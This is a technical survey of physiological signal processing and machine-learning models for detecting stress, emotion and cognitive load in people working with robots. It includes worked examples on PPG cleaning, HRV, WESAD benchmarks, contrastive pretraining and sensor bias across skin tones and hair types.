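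When someone holds or hugs a robot, its camera may not capture them, but the robot is touching their skin. In *Feasibility of Embedded Photoplethysmography Sensing in Short-Duration Tactile Interactions With Pocket-Sized Robots*, Datta and Frederiksen (2026) built a PPG sensor and an accelerometer into a 7-centimetre robot they had designed for anxious children to squeeze. They tested it on 26 people at a university, mostly aged 20 to 30. Each person held the robot still for 40 seconds, pressed its buttons for 40 seconds, and held it still for another 40, while wearing a commercial heart-rate sensor as a reference. The reference sensor was also optical, so it may have made errors too.

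After the sessions, the cleaning software ran on a server and discarded readings whenever the acceleration over the past second had varied beyond a threshold. For five seconds after such a movement, it replaced each reading with the median of recent ones, to give the sensor time to settle against the skin again. It left all other readings unchanged.

Discarding the shaken readings reduced the average error from 29.1 to 24.2 percent, and smoothing reduced it further to 22.7 percent. At a heart rate of 80 beats per minute, that is still an error of about 18 beats per minute. The software discarded 42 percent of the readings in the process.

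Datta and Frederiksen report that the cleaned readings were statistically equivalent to the reference within 5 beats a minute. This equivalence applies only to the average difference, in which readings that are too high cancel out readings that are too low. The raw readings were closer on average, at 1.4 beats a minute too low compared with about 4.3 after cleaning.

Single readings were much less useful. The researchers sorted them into low (under 75 beats a minute), medium and high (over 95), and 48 percent were classified correctly. Always answering "medium" would have been right 46 percent of the time. About 38 percent of the high heart rates were classified as low, probably because squeezing the robot briefly stops blood from flowing under the sensor. A frightened child may well squeeze hardest when their heart is racing, which is when a correct reading matters most. Datta and Frederiksen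 conclude that the sensor alone should not trigger a response to stress. They suggest adding touch sensors beside the optical window, so that the software uses the signal only when skin is pressed against the window.

### Cleaning, step by step

The first step is to filter out frequencies that can't belong to the signal, such as the slow drift that breathing adds to an ECG or the hum of mains electricity at 50 or 60 cycles a second. Filtering can't remove noise at the same frequency as the signal. Someone walking at two steps a second shakes a wristband 120 times a minute, which looks like a pulse of 120 in a PPG recording. Some software estimates the shaking from an accelerometer and subtracts it. Datta and Frederiksen chose not to do this because a squeeze can completely stop the pulse from reaching the sensor, and subtraction can't recover it.

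Filters for live systems are weaker than those for finished recordings because they can't use data from after each moment. They also usually add a delay.

The software then locates the beats. Each heartbeat produces a sharp spike in an ECG but a rounded hump in PPG, so its timing is less certain in PPG. Timing precision also depends on the sampling rate. *Wearable-Based Emotion Recognition Using Electrocardiogram and Galvanic Skin Response and Instrumentation Audit* (Bulbul, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) lists the rates in WESAD, a popular stress dataset, as 700 samples a second for the chest ECG, 64 for the wrist PPG and 4 for the wrist EDA. Four is enough for skin conductance, which changes slowly. But PPG samples at 64 a second are almost 16 milliseconds apart, which is coarse for measuring differences of 20 or 30 milliseconds between beats.

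Those differences are the basis of a common HRV measure, the root mean square of successive differences:

RMSSD = √(mean of the squared differences between neighbouring intervals)

Suppose that the intervals between heartbeats are 800, 810, 790, 830 and 800 milliseconds. The differences between successive intervals are 10, −20, 40 and −30. Their squares are 100, 400, 1,600 and 900, with a mean of 750, so RMSSD, the square root of that mean, is about 27 milliseconds. If the software misses the beat between the third and fourth intervals, those two intervals merge into one of 1,620 milliseconds. The differences become 10, 810 and −820, and RMSSD rises to about 665 milliseconds. The table shows this error and two ways of repairing it.

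| Treatment | Intervals (ms) | RMSSD (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Every beat found | 800, 810, 790, 830, 800 | 27 |
| One beat missed | 800, 810, 1620, 800 | 665 |
| Long interval deleted, gap closed | 800, 810, 800 | 10 |
| Long interval split in half | 800, 810, 810, 810, 800 | 7 |

Neither repair restores the value of 27, because the time of the missing beat is lost. A single repair makes little difference in a five-minute recording, but with only a few seconds of data it is better to report no value.

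Average heart rate is less sensitive to a missed beat, but at this heart rate, one missed beat in 30 seconds still lengthens the average interval by about 22 milliseconds. The robot arm in the box-packing experiment could slow down when the average interval shortened by more than 20 milliseconds. Unless the software detected the error, a single missed beat could speed the arm up, and the return to normal half a minute later could slow it down again, even if the packer's state had not changed.

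A quality check should catch such errors before the software calculates anything. It can flag any interval that differs from its neighbours by more than, say, 25 percent, and any heart rate outside a plausible range. But a plausible heart rate may still be wrong. In *Collecting Real-Life Psychophysiological Data via Wearables to Better Understand Child Behavior*, a wristband kept reporting a heart rate after it came off the child's wrist. Its EDA and skin temperature readings fell to zero, so comparing the sensors would have exposed the error.

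*Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements* compared a consumer watch with research devices and found that movement affected the watch's heart rate readings less, probably because the watch had already smoothed the data or removed artefacts. Such a watch may be fine for heart rate but doesn't suit HRV, since smoothing removes some of the variation that HRV measures.

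Many published datasets lack the information needed to repeat these checks. Bulbul and colleagues examined five that emotion researchers often use and found that they generally documented sampling rates, but rarely electrode-skin contact quality or how the sensors were calibrated. When two models are tested on different datasets and one scores higher, it can be impossible to tell whether the model or the recording was better.

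After the check, the software rejects any data that failed. Fakorede, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a typical sequence for EEG in *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups*. They kept frequencies between 0.1 and 30 cycles a second, ran an automatic method that reduces bursts of noise, and cut the recording into one-second pieces around each sound people heard. They then discarded any piece where the voltage exceeded 100 microvolts in either direction.

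Discarding bad signals can bias the data because they don't occur at random. In the pocket robot, the discarded readings came from moments of strong movement, which may be when a child is most upset. Software should therefore record how much data it discards and during which activity, and a live system should be able to output "no reading".

The next step is to divide the remaining signal into windows and calculate one set of numbers for each. A 10-second window holds about 12 heartbeats at 75 beats a minute, and a 30-second window about 37. Longer windows give steadier values but reflect changes later, and averaging may hide a brief fright. Windows for different signals may need different start times, because a brain response can begin within half a second of a robot's mistake, while the skin response may take four seconds.

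Finally, the software corrects for the person's own baseline. A common method is

z = (current value − resting average) / resting standard deviation

One worker has an average resting heart rate of 60 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 4, and another has an average of 78 with a standard deviation of 6. If their heart rates are now 72 and 84, the first is 3 standard deviations above the resting average and the second is 1. The first worker's heart rate is still lower, but it has risen much more relative to its usual variation at rest.

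The resting recording has to match the job in posture, because if a worker sits for the baseline and then stands to work, standing alone will raise the score. Dry electrodes also need time to settle, which is one reason Peeters and colleagues had people sit for 15 minutes before the first task. Even with a good baseline, a higher score can't show whether the cause is stress or exertion.

### Noise, clocks and identity near a robot

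Motors and their power electronics can produce electrical interference, and EEG is especially vulnerable because its voltages are so small. Robots also make people turn their heads, reach and flinch, which adds noise to the recordings. Rihet, Clodic and Roy (2024), in *Robot Noise*, recorded 30 people at three levels of mental effort and found that noise caused by the robot affected EEG and PPG but not EDA. After they changed the preprocessing, EEG recovered and classified mental effort better than EDA did.

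To find the source of such noise in a new set-up, a designer can record someone sitting still while the robot is off, then on but motionless, then moving at a distance. Noise that appears when the power comes on is probably electrical, while noise that appears only when the person starts working with the robot more likely comes from their own movement.

Each sensor has its own clock, and two clocks whose rates differ by 50 parts per million drift apart by 0.18 seconds in an hour. This hardly matters for skin conductance, but it can spoil the analysis of a brain response that lasts a third of a second.

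Sense4HRI, the software that Scheibl and colleagues wrote for the ROS 2 robot platform, stores the sensor's own timestamp with each message and relates it to the robot system's time when the message arrives. A program can use the two times to estimate how far apart the clocks are. The estimate includes the time the message spent in transit, so if the Bluetooth delay varies, the sensor's clock will appear irregular.

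Another widely used program, Lab Streaming Layer, repeatedly measures the clock offset between the computers that send and receive data. *A Framework for Monitoring Human Physiological Response during Human Robot Collaborative Task* (2019) uses it to align body signals with markers generated automatically whenever the robot approaches the person, changes speed or stops. Peeters and colleagues had researchers mark events by hand to the nearest second, which was adequate because they analysed whole tasks lasting minutes, but would be too coarse for measuring a person's reaction to a single arm movement.

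Sensor data also has to be matched to the right person. Sense4HRI gives every data stream an address that includes the person, the type of sensor and the device, such as `/humans/physiological/p1/eeg/headset_1/features`. Two workers can then wear the same model of headset without their data mixing. Sense4HRI also keeps raw measurements separate from calculated ones, so a researcher who finds a fault in the beat detector can fix it and rerun it on the original signal.

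The address doesn't show whether "p1" is the person in front of the camera, and the single-user demonstration assumes that it is. To support several users, Scheibl and colleagues propose estimating each sensor's distance from the strength of its radio signal and comparing this with the distance the camera measures. But two people standing side by side would be at nearly the same distance. A designer could also ask each wearer to raise an arm at the start and check which accelerometer moves.

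### Skin tone, hair and body type

PPG depends on light passing through the skin, and melanin absorbs some of it, especially the green light that most watches use. Studies disagree on whether this makes heart-rate readings less accurate. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of ten studies. Four found no difference by skin tone, four found larger errors on darker skin, and two had mixed results. All ten relied on people's judgements of skin colour.

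Mulholland and colleagues measured pigmentation with an instrument instead. They had 28 adults rest, cycle and recover while wearing three optical devices and a chest strap. Darker skin increased the average error for only one device, by about 1 beat a minute. But the ten people with dark skin, 36 percent of the group, accounted for 50 percent of the unexplained missing data from the Apple Watch and 85 percent from an armband sold for monitoring workers. They also accounted for 56 to 62 percent of the outliers on each device.

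The researchers removed these outliers (1 to 3 percent of the data) before comparing the errors, so the small difference in accuracy applies only to the remaining readings. A robot that adapts only when it has a good reading could adapt less often for darker-skinned workers, even if its average error were the same for everyone. Designers should compare both error and missing data between groups.

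Body fat may weaken the PPG signal more than pigmentation does. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which signal strength fell by up to 15 percent between the lightest and darkest skin, and by over 60 percent between normal weight and severe obesity. In the paper's own test of four watches on 58 people, errors were more scattered among people with a higher body mass index and those with the darkest skin in the sample. Only four people were in the darkest group, so the second finding is weak. Both experiments used stationary cycling to limit arm movement, and neither shows how the devices would perform on a packer.

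The differences are much larger for fNIRS, whose light passes through hair and scalp twice. In *Quantifying the Impact of Hair and Skin Characteristics on Signal Quality*, Yücel, Anderson and colleagues (2024) measured 115 people. At the back of the head, the detected light was about 147 times weaker for people at the dark end of the hair-colour scale than for those at the other end, which included people with no hair. At the side of the head, it was 26 times weaker for the darkest skin than for the lightest. *Evaluating the reliability of functional near-infrared spectroscopy data* also found more unusable channels in people with darker skin and in those with black or red hair.

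Better equipment can close much of this gap. Yücel and colleagues estimated that a sensitive detector would make 100 percent of channels usable in people whose hair and skin absorbed the least light, and 89 percent in those whose hair and skin absorbed the most. With a detector 20 times less sensitive, the figures would be 98 and 50 percent. Moving hair aside also helped. The researchers judged contact by how similar the heartbeat looked at two wavelengths of light, and this score rose from 0.63 to 0.76 at the back of the head after careful adjustment of the cap.

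Thick or braided hair can keep EEG electrodes from reaching the scalp. Fakorede and colleagues used eight electrodes with flexible bristles, placed mostly along the midline of the head, and discussed hairstyles with participants before the visit. They lost 8.3 percent of the data from 17 White participants and 9.9 percent from 17 participants of other backgrounds, nine of whom had textured hair. Data quality was statistically equivalent in 16 of 18 comparisons. They didn't test a standard cap for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bristles from that of the preparation, and eight electrodes leave most of the head unmeasured. *Design and Test Novel EEG Electrode Attachments for Type 4 Afro-textured Hairstyles* (Broor, Ogunniyi and colleagues, 2026) describes 3D-printed holders that use braids or twists to anchor each electrode, so people don't have to undo their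 hair to take part.

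## Training models to recognise emotion and stress

The cleaned data is a set of windows, each with its signals and a label. Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, and developers hope that it will also work for people whose data was not used in training. The four main approaches differ in how much a person designs by hand and how much data the model needs. Researchers have tested all four on the same small dataset.

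### The WESAD dataset

*Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) presents recordings of 15 people with an average age of 27.5, 12 of them men. Each wore a chest strap and a wristband for about two hours. They read magazines for 20 minutes (labelled neutral), watched funny video clips for six and a half minutes (amusement), and spent about ten minutes giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in a version of the Trier Social Stress Test (stress).

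The stress test had a stronger effect on arousal than the clips. Average arousal ratings were 2.5 after the magazines, 3.0 after the clips and 6.8 after the stress test. The periods differ in length, so 53 percent of the windows are neutral, 30 percent stress and 17 percent amusement. Labelling every window "neutral" is therefore 53 percent accurate. If the task is only to detect stress, labelling every window "not stressed" is 70 percent accurate.

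### Hand-made features and a random forest

In the oldest approach, a researcher chooses which properties of the signal to use, such as average heart rate or the number of skin conductance responses. Software calculates these features for each window, and a classifier learns which combinations go with which label.

A common choice of classifier is a random forest, whose decision trees each ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Each tree trains on a random sample of the windows and picks each question from a random subset of the features, so different trees make different mistakes. The training software chooses questions that leave the resulting groups as uniform as possible. Schmidt and colleagues measured this with entropy:

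entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of a group's windows that have a given label, and the sum runs over the labels. A group that is half stressed and half calm has an entropy of 1. If a question about heart rate splits it into two equal groups, one 90 percent stressed and the other 90 percent calm, the entropy of each is 0.47, so the question gains 0.53.

This approach can work with data from a dozen people. Schmidt and colleagues trained on 14 people and tested on the fifteenth, repeating this until each person had been the test case. Using the wristband's pulse, skin conductance and temperature signals, a forest of 100 decision trees distinguished stress from the other two states with 88 percent accuracy, and distinguished all three states from one another with 76 percent accuracy.

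A random forest typically fails on people whose sensor values differ from those in the training data. If a tree tests whether skin conductance exceeds 2 microsiemens, the result will be the same all day for someone whose conductance never rises above 1. The forest also can't use any pattern that the researcher left out of the features.

### One minute of wrist data

In one minute, the WESAD wristband produces 10,080 readings of pulse, skin conductance, temperature and movement. Software reduces them to a few features and compares these with the wearer's resting values. Here is an invented example:

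| Feature | This minute | Resting average (standard deviation) | Standard deviations from rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 84 | 70 (5) | +2.8 |
| Skin conductance responses | 6 | 2 (2) | +2.0 |
| Skin conductance level (microsiemens) | 3.1 | 2.5 (0.4) | +1.5 |
| Skin temperature (°C) | 32.6 | 33.0 (0.4) | −1.0 |

Suppose people in the training data rated their own arousal, and 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as high. One tree checks whether heart rate is more than 1.5 standard deviations above rest, then whether the number of skin responses is more than one standard deviation above rest. Both are true for this minute, so it falls in a group with 20 training minutes, 18 of them high in arousal, and the tree's estimate is 0.90. Another tree starts with temperature and puts the minute in a group where only 8 of 20 were high, so its estimate is 0.40. The forest averages the estimates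 from all 100 trees and outputs, say, 0.72.

This is a usable probability only if the forest is calibrated, meaning that about 72 percent of the minutes scoring 0.72 really are high in arousal. Developers often balance the training data so that half of it is high arousal. If the true share in a working day is one minute in ten, the output is much too high. The correction is to convert it to odds and multiply by the odds of high arousal in the real setting:

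(0.72 / 0.28) × (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.29

Odds of 0.29 correspond to a probability of about 22 percent.

### Neural networks on raw signals

A neural network can learn its own features directly from the signal. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (Simon and Chetouani, 2026) uses a network that takes 240 readings a minute from each of six WESAD wristband channels: pulse, skin conductance, temperature and three directions of movement. Its first layers slide small filters along each channel, and each filter responds to a short pattern such as a sudden rise. A transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of a sequence, then combines the patterns across the minute. The last layer outputs a probability for each state.

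Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one window is

loss = −log(probability given to the correct label)

If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.3. After each batch of windows, the software changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

Simon and Chetouani filtered even the "raw" signals and reduced them all to four readings a second, too few to time individual heartbeats precisely.

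On unseen people, this network identified the three states with 84.0 percent accuracy, compared with 80.7 percent for a random forest on the same data. The gain in macro-F1 was smaller, from 75.4 to 77.1. A network has many more weights to set than a forest has questions, so it needs more data. WESAD is smaller than Simon and Chetouani's 11,044 windows suggest, because each window shared 57 of its 60 seconds with the next and all came from 15 people. A network can reduce its training loss by memorising how those people's signals look, which doesn't help with anyone else. This may be why hand-made features usually beat raw signals in *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which compared them on 19 datasets.

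### Pretraining on unlabelled recordings

Labels are expensive, but a wristband can record unlabelled data for weeks. Self-supervised pretraining uses such recordings to teach a network the general patterns in body signals before a developer trains it on a small labelled set.

In the contrastive version, software takes a batch of windows and makes two altered copies of each. In *Cross-dataset generalizability analysis of multimodal self-supervised learning for stress recognition*, Can, Benouis and André (2026) altered the copies by adding random noise and shuffling sections of the signal. The network's encoder then turns each copy into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. Training moves embeddings from the same window closer together and those from different windows further apart. Afterwards the developer adds a small classifier to the encoder and trains it on labelled data.

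Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, write the loss for two copies i and j of the same window as

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ) / τ) ]

- zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of the two copies.
- sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.
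- τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar wrong matches. Alchieri and colleagues set it to 0.1, and Can and colleagues to 0.4.
- The top of the fraction is large when the two copies have similar embeddings.
- The sum at the bottom runs over every copy k in the batch except i itself, so it includes the correct partner j and all the wrong ones.

The fraction is the probability of picking the correct partner out of the batch. Four windows give eight copies, so each copy has one correct partner and six wrong ones. If all seven are equally similar to it, the loss is log 7, or 1.95. If the correct partner has a similarity of 0.8 and the others 0.2, then with τ at 0.1 the loss is 0.015.

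This kind of training goes wrong when the alterations remove information that the later task needs. An encoder trained to treat a window and its shuffled copy as equivalent is unlikely to record whether skin conductance was rising or falling. The loss also pushes apart the representations of any two different windows, even if they were recorded a minute apart from the same calm person.

Can and colleagues tested whether pretraining on another dataset helps. They pretrained a network on recordings of people speaking in public, without using the labels, then trained a classifier on WESAD and tested it on unseen people. It reached an F1 score of 96.4. Pretraining with the public-speaking labels gave 97.1, and training the same network only on WESAD gave 97.6, so neither form of pretraining helped. The classifier still learned from the labels of the other 14 people in WESAD, so the experiment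 doesn't show how well pretraining without labels works when labels are scarce, which is the main reason to use it.

### Matching signals to descriptions

A person's description of a feeling can give much more detail than a rating such as 4 out of 5. *EEVR* (Singh, Budhiraja et al., 2024) used finger sensors to record EDA and PPG while 37 people watched eight immersive videos in a virtual-reality headset. Participants were then interviewed about what they had felt during each video. This gave 296 recordings, each paired with a description.

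Singh and colleagues used these pairs for contrastive language-signal pretraining (CLSP). One encoder, a small network, turns hand-made features of the signal into an embedding s. Another, a pretrained language model called DistilBERT, turns the description into an embedding t of the same length. The loss takes the same form as before, with descriptions in place of altered copies:

loss(i) = −log [ exp(sim(sᵢ, tᵢ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(sᵢ, tₖ) / τ) ]

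Here sᵢ and tᵢ belong to the same person and video, and the sum runs over all descriptions in the batch. The standard form of this method also matches each description to the recordings and averages the two losses. To classify a new recording, the software compares its embedding with those of short phrases such as "Data of positive emotion class" and picks the closest.

The table shows accuracy on unseen people, using EDA.

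| What the model predicts | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reported arousal, high or low | 57% | 77% |
| Reported valence, high or low | 62% | 70% |
| Type of video, positive or negative | 87% | 64% |

The descriptions seem to improve recognition of how people felt but make it harder to recognise what they were watching. A language model given only the descriptions identified the type of video 97 percent of the time, so they did contain information about the videos. The matching must have lost something that the simpler network had used.

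The two columns may also come from different sets of recordings. The unrounded accuracies without descriptions, 87.39 and 61.86 percent, correspond to 291 and 206 out of 333, and no whole number out of 296 gives either. The larger set would include 37 resting periods, which Singh and colleagues labelled negative and are probably easy to recognise. Removing them may explain some of the drop from 87 to 64 percent.

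CLSP needs paired descriptions, which take longer to collect than ratings, and 296 pairs are very few for this kind of training. Without any training on WESAD, the model classified arousal in that dataset with 75 percent accuracy from EDA and PPG together, compared with 92 percent for a network trained on WESAD. With EDA alone, its accuracy was only 53 percent.

A developer can also give a language model the measurements by writing "heart rate 84, resting average 70" into a prompt and asking how stressed the person is. The model receives only the summaries the developer includes. Its answer may come with a fluent explanation that fits a person climbing stairs just as well as a stressed one, so the model needs to be tested on unseen people, just as a random forest does.

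### Foundation models for body signals

A foundation model is a network that developers pretrain on a large and varied collection of data so that others can reuse it for many tasks. Alchieri and colleagues compiled a list of such models for body signals, including these from 2025 and 2026:

| Signal | Year | Hours of training data | People | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG | 2025 | about 57,000 | about 14,000 | Clinical recordings |
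| PPG | 2025 | about 40,000 | about 120 | Wearables |
| Several signals | 2025 | about 15,000 | Not given | Mixed |
| EEG | 2025 | about 350,000 | Unclear | Clinical recordings |
| EDA | 2026 | about 20,700 | 436 | Wristbands |

Alchieri and colleagues list about nine people for the EEG model. This is surely a misprint, because each person would have needed more than four years of continuous recording. The researchers also give no emotion or stress scores for this model.

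The EDA model in the last row is UME, which the researchers built themselves. It turns a minute of skin conductance into 64 numbers. To test it, they kept the network fixed and trained only a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) on those numbers. The tasks included detecting stress, engagement, cognitive load and sleep in datasets not used to train UME.

UME did better than 12 basic features, such as the mean and maximum, in 14 of 15 experiments. It performed about as well as 45 features designed for EDA, so a developer who already has good EDA features would gain little from switching to UME. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that guessing gives 0.5, rarely exceeded 0.7 with any method.

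The content of the training data may be a bigger obstacle than the amount. More than half of UME's training hours came from two sleep studies with a total of 27 people. These recordings are useful for learning overnight patterns in skin conductance, but they probably capture few responses to stressors such as arguments or deadlines.

Models can do surprisingly well on body signals without having been trained on them. Simon and Chetouani passed WESAD wrist data through three fixed models, two trained on general time series and one on speech, and fed the outputs to a simple classifier. The speech model reached 76.7 percent accuracy and the time-series models reached 77.1 and 81.2 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for the random forest. These results are close to the forest's, but they aren't a reason to replace it.

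### Adapting a model to one person

People differ so much that the same model can work well for one person and badly for another. When Schmidt and colleagues tested a classifier on each person in WESAD separately, its accuracy ranged from 82 to 100 percent for detecting stress and from 69 to 98 percent for distinguishing all three states.

**Baseline correction** is the easiest remedy, because it needs only a resting recording. Many researchers instead scale each person's signal using the whole session, as Simon and Chetouani did. A live system can't do this, because the rest of the session hasn't been recorded yet. Alchieri and colleagues left out such scaling, arguing that a new user has no history and that a fixed correction goes out of date as the person's signals change.

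**Unlabelled history** can also help. For each new window, Simon and Chetouani's system finds the 16 most similar windows from the same person and condenses them into two sets of numbers, γ and β, which adjust the network's internal features:

adjusted feature = γ × original feature + β

This raised accuracy from 84.0 to 87.9 percent without any labels from that person, and about 71 percent of people benefited. When the system could use only the person's earlier windows and filled the gaps with other people's windows, accuracy was still 87.3 percent.

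**Calibration and fine-tuning** use labelled examples from the new person. Simon and Chetouani continued training the network on about 8 labelled windows, which gave 88.1 percent, and on about 40, which gave 96.2 percent. The second figure may overstate the benefit of calibration. A person's data lasts only about 37 minutes, so 40 one-minute windows spread across it would cover nearly all of it, and most of the test windows would share signal with a window the network had already seen with its label. A fairer test would calibrate on one day and test on another. It would also account for the burden on users, who have to be stressed to provide labelled examples of stress.

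A model trained on only one person's data doesn't have to handle differences between people. *A cross-domain framework for emotion and stress detection* (Almadhor, Ojo and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison on WESAD in which such models reached 95 percent accuracy and general models about 67 percent. Each person's training and test data come from a single two-hour session, so the comparison gives little evidence of how accurate a personal model would be even the next day.

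**Grouping similar people** is a compromise in which the developer trains one model for each group and gives a new user the model for the group they most resemble. It is difficult to find a resemblance that matters. When Simon and Chetouani's system retrieved similar windows only from other people, accuracy fell to 78.9 percent, below that of the network with no personalisation. This wasn't a direct test of grouping, but it shows that a similar-looking signal from someone else can mislead a model.

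### Combining signals, and losing one

Heart rate rises with exertion and skin conductance rises with heat, so a model that has both signals can sometimes rule out exertion or heat as the cause of a change. In early fusion, the developer puts the features from all sensors into one list and trains a single model on it. In late fusion, each signal has its own model, and the software combines the probabilities from these models. Many neural networks combine signals at an intermediate stage, using a separate encoder for each signal followed by shared layers.

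The gains from combining signals vary widely. In WESAD, a random forest detected stress with 76 percent accuracy from wrist EDA, 84 percent from PPG, and 88 percent from those two signals plus skin temperature. Can and colleagues found a larger gain with a pretrained network, which scored between 72 and 82 percent on single signals and 96 percent on four combined. *Systematic Literature Review of Machine Learning Methods for Emotion Recognition* (2026), which covers 70 studies, reports that adding other signals to EEG improved results by 3 to 5 percentage points on one popular dataset and by 25 to 35 on two others.

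More sensors don't always help. Adding wristband data to the chest strap data in WESAD didn't improve the best result. In the EEVR experiment, CLSP predicted arousal with 77 percent accuracy from EDA but only 70 percent from EDA and PPG together. When the training data comes from few people, each extra feature gives the model another chance to fit a coincidental pattern.

A model that relies on several signals must also handle the loss of one. Suppose the skin electrodes come loose during the minute in the worked example. An early-fusion forest still needs a value for skin conductance. If the software fills in the resting average, both skin features become zero, which the forest has learned to associate with calm. Its estimate may fall from 0.72 to below 0.5 although the person's state hasn't changed.

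Late fusion handles this more easily, because the software can average over whichever signals remain:

p = Σ wₘpₘ / Σ wₘ

where pₘ is the estimate from signal m, wₘ is the weight the developer gives that signal, and both sums include only the working sensors. If PPG gives 0.6 and EDA gives 0.9 with equal weights, the result is 0.75, and it becomes 0.6 when the EDA fails. That is still a jump, so the software should report which sensors the estimate rests on. With early fusion, a developer can randomly blank out whole signals during training so that the model learns to manage without them. Either way, it is easy to test the system by deleting each signal in turn from recorded data and measuring how far the accuracy falls.

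### Why scores near 99 percent on WESAD mean little

Some of the highest scores come from models tested on the same people they were trained on. Almadhor and colleagues reported 98 percent accuracy on the three states after randomly dividing 135,650 rows of chest data into training, validation and test sets. That is about 9,000 rows per person, or more than one for every second of a two-hour session. The test rows therefore came from people in the training set, and often from almost the same moments as training rows, which is a form of data leakage.

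Can and colleagues tested their model on people whose data was not used to train it and still reached an F1 score of 99.4 for detecting stress. But participants talked during the stress test, and Schmidt and colleagues warn that their classifiers may have partly learned to detect speech. Breathing alone gave 88 percent accuracy, and the most useful single feature was the variation in people's exhalation length. Everyone also had the neutral period first, so any measure that drifts over a session, such as skin temperature, can help identify that period.

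WESAD is also too small to rank good models. If accuracy for one person falls from 100 to 70 percent, the average over 15 people falls by two points, which is more than the gap between many published results. Researchers have used WESAD so often that they tune their methods to it. For example, Can and colleagues took their main settings from an earlier search on WESAD.

A high score for stress can also hide a failure to recognise anything else. Schmidt and colleagues' best three-state model was right about 80 percent of the time, yet it recognised only about 35 percent of the amusement windows and called more than half of them neutral. (The published table labels its rows as the model's estimates, but the totals match the dataset only if the rows are the true states.)

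A network pretrained on public-speaking data scored 76 when Can and colleagues applied it to recordings from the daily lives of 14 students. WESAD is still useful for finding bugs in new software, because a model that can't detect a ten-minute public-speaking and arithmetic test probably has a bug.

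## Inferring cognitive load, fatigue and intended behaviour

A robot beside a worker usually has to detect smaller changes than the WESAD stress test produced, such as when a difficult assembly step demands more of the worker's attention or the worker tires late in a shift. It may also need to detect that the worker is about to reach forward or has just seen it make a mistake.

### How mental effort shows in the brain, eyes and heart

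Two EEG rhythms are the most common brain markers of cognitive load. Theta waves over the front of the head grow stronger when someone holds information in mind or has to override a habit. Alpha waves over the parietal region, towards the back of the head, grow weaker. Alpha is strong when large groups of neurons are idling in step, and it fades when they start to process different things. Some researchers combine the two:

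workload index = frontal theta power / parietal alpha power

*Capturing Mental Workload Through Physiological Sensors in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Pereira, Sigcha and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 experiments, in one of which this index peaked during the hardest phases of an assembly task. However, the review's table of EEG ratios lists a high theta-to-alpha ratio as a sign of relaxation. Theta also rises in drowsy people, so designers should check which way the ratio moves in their own task before basing a rule on it.

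Near-infrared sensors (fNIRS) on the forehead measure blood oxygenation in the prefrontal cortex, which is active in planning and working memory. Brain tissue uses more oxygen when it is active, and within seconds the blood vessels deliver more than it needs, so oxygenation rises with mental effort.

Pupils widen with effort, usually by less than half a millimetre, while changes in light can alter them by several millimetres. Chen, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human–Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions*, used the low/high index of pupillary activity (LHIPA), which depends on how the pupil fluctuates instead of how wide it is. In simplified form,

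LHIPA = slow fluctuations / fast fluctuations

The slow fluctuations include the pupil's adjustment to light, and the fast ones increase with mental effort, so a low LHIPA indicates a high load.

Heart rate variability (HRV) usually falls with mental effort. At rest, the parasympathetic nerves vary the heart rate with each breath. Effort weakens their influence, so the intervals between beats become more even.

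Each marker also responds to things other than mental effort.

| Marker | With higher load | Light | Speech | Physical effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta and alpha rhythms | Theta up, alpha down | Alpha rises sharply when the eyes close | Jaw and tongue muscles add noise | Neck muscles and head movements add noise |
| Prefrontal oxygenation | Up | Room light can leak into the sensors | Altered breathing changes blood flow to the brain | Blood pressure and scalp blood flow rise |
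| Pupil size | Up | Has a much larger effect than mental effort | Planning what to say widens the pupil | Widens the pupil |
| LHIPA | Down | Less effect than on size, but looking back and forth between bright and dark areas adds fluctuations | As for pupil size | Arousal from exertion can look like mental effort |
| HRV | Down | Little direct effect | Irregular breathing can raise or lower it | Falls as the heart speeds up |

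Practice poses a different problem because it changes the load itself. In *Cognitive Load Estimation Using Brain Foundation Models and Interpretability for BCIs* (Shama, Emmanouilidou and Tashev, 2026), 30 people, most of them new to flying or to virtual reality, flew a simulated aircraft over five days. The training software scored their load from flight data, difficulty and skill, and the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.64. If a developer labels every flight in turbulence "high load", many of the labels will be wrong by the fifth day.

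### Workload experiments with robots

Of the 25 experiments that Pereira and colleagues reviewed, 13 measured brain activity, 10 heart activity, 7 skin conductance and 4 eye activity. The experiments had between 2 and 48 participants, with a median of 13. Thirteen used assembly tasks and four used construction tasks, mostly under controlled conditions. In 19 of the 25 experiments, participants also reported their own experience, most often through the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

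The results for the heart are inconsistent. Heart rate did not differ clearly between conditions in three experiments, but it rose with load in two others. In an experiment where 36 people assembled parts with and without a robot, skin conductance and RMSSD, the HRV measure based on differences between successive beats, were both higher without the robot. The skin conductance result suggests that the robot made the work easier, but the RMSSD result suggests that it made the work harder.

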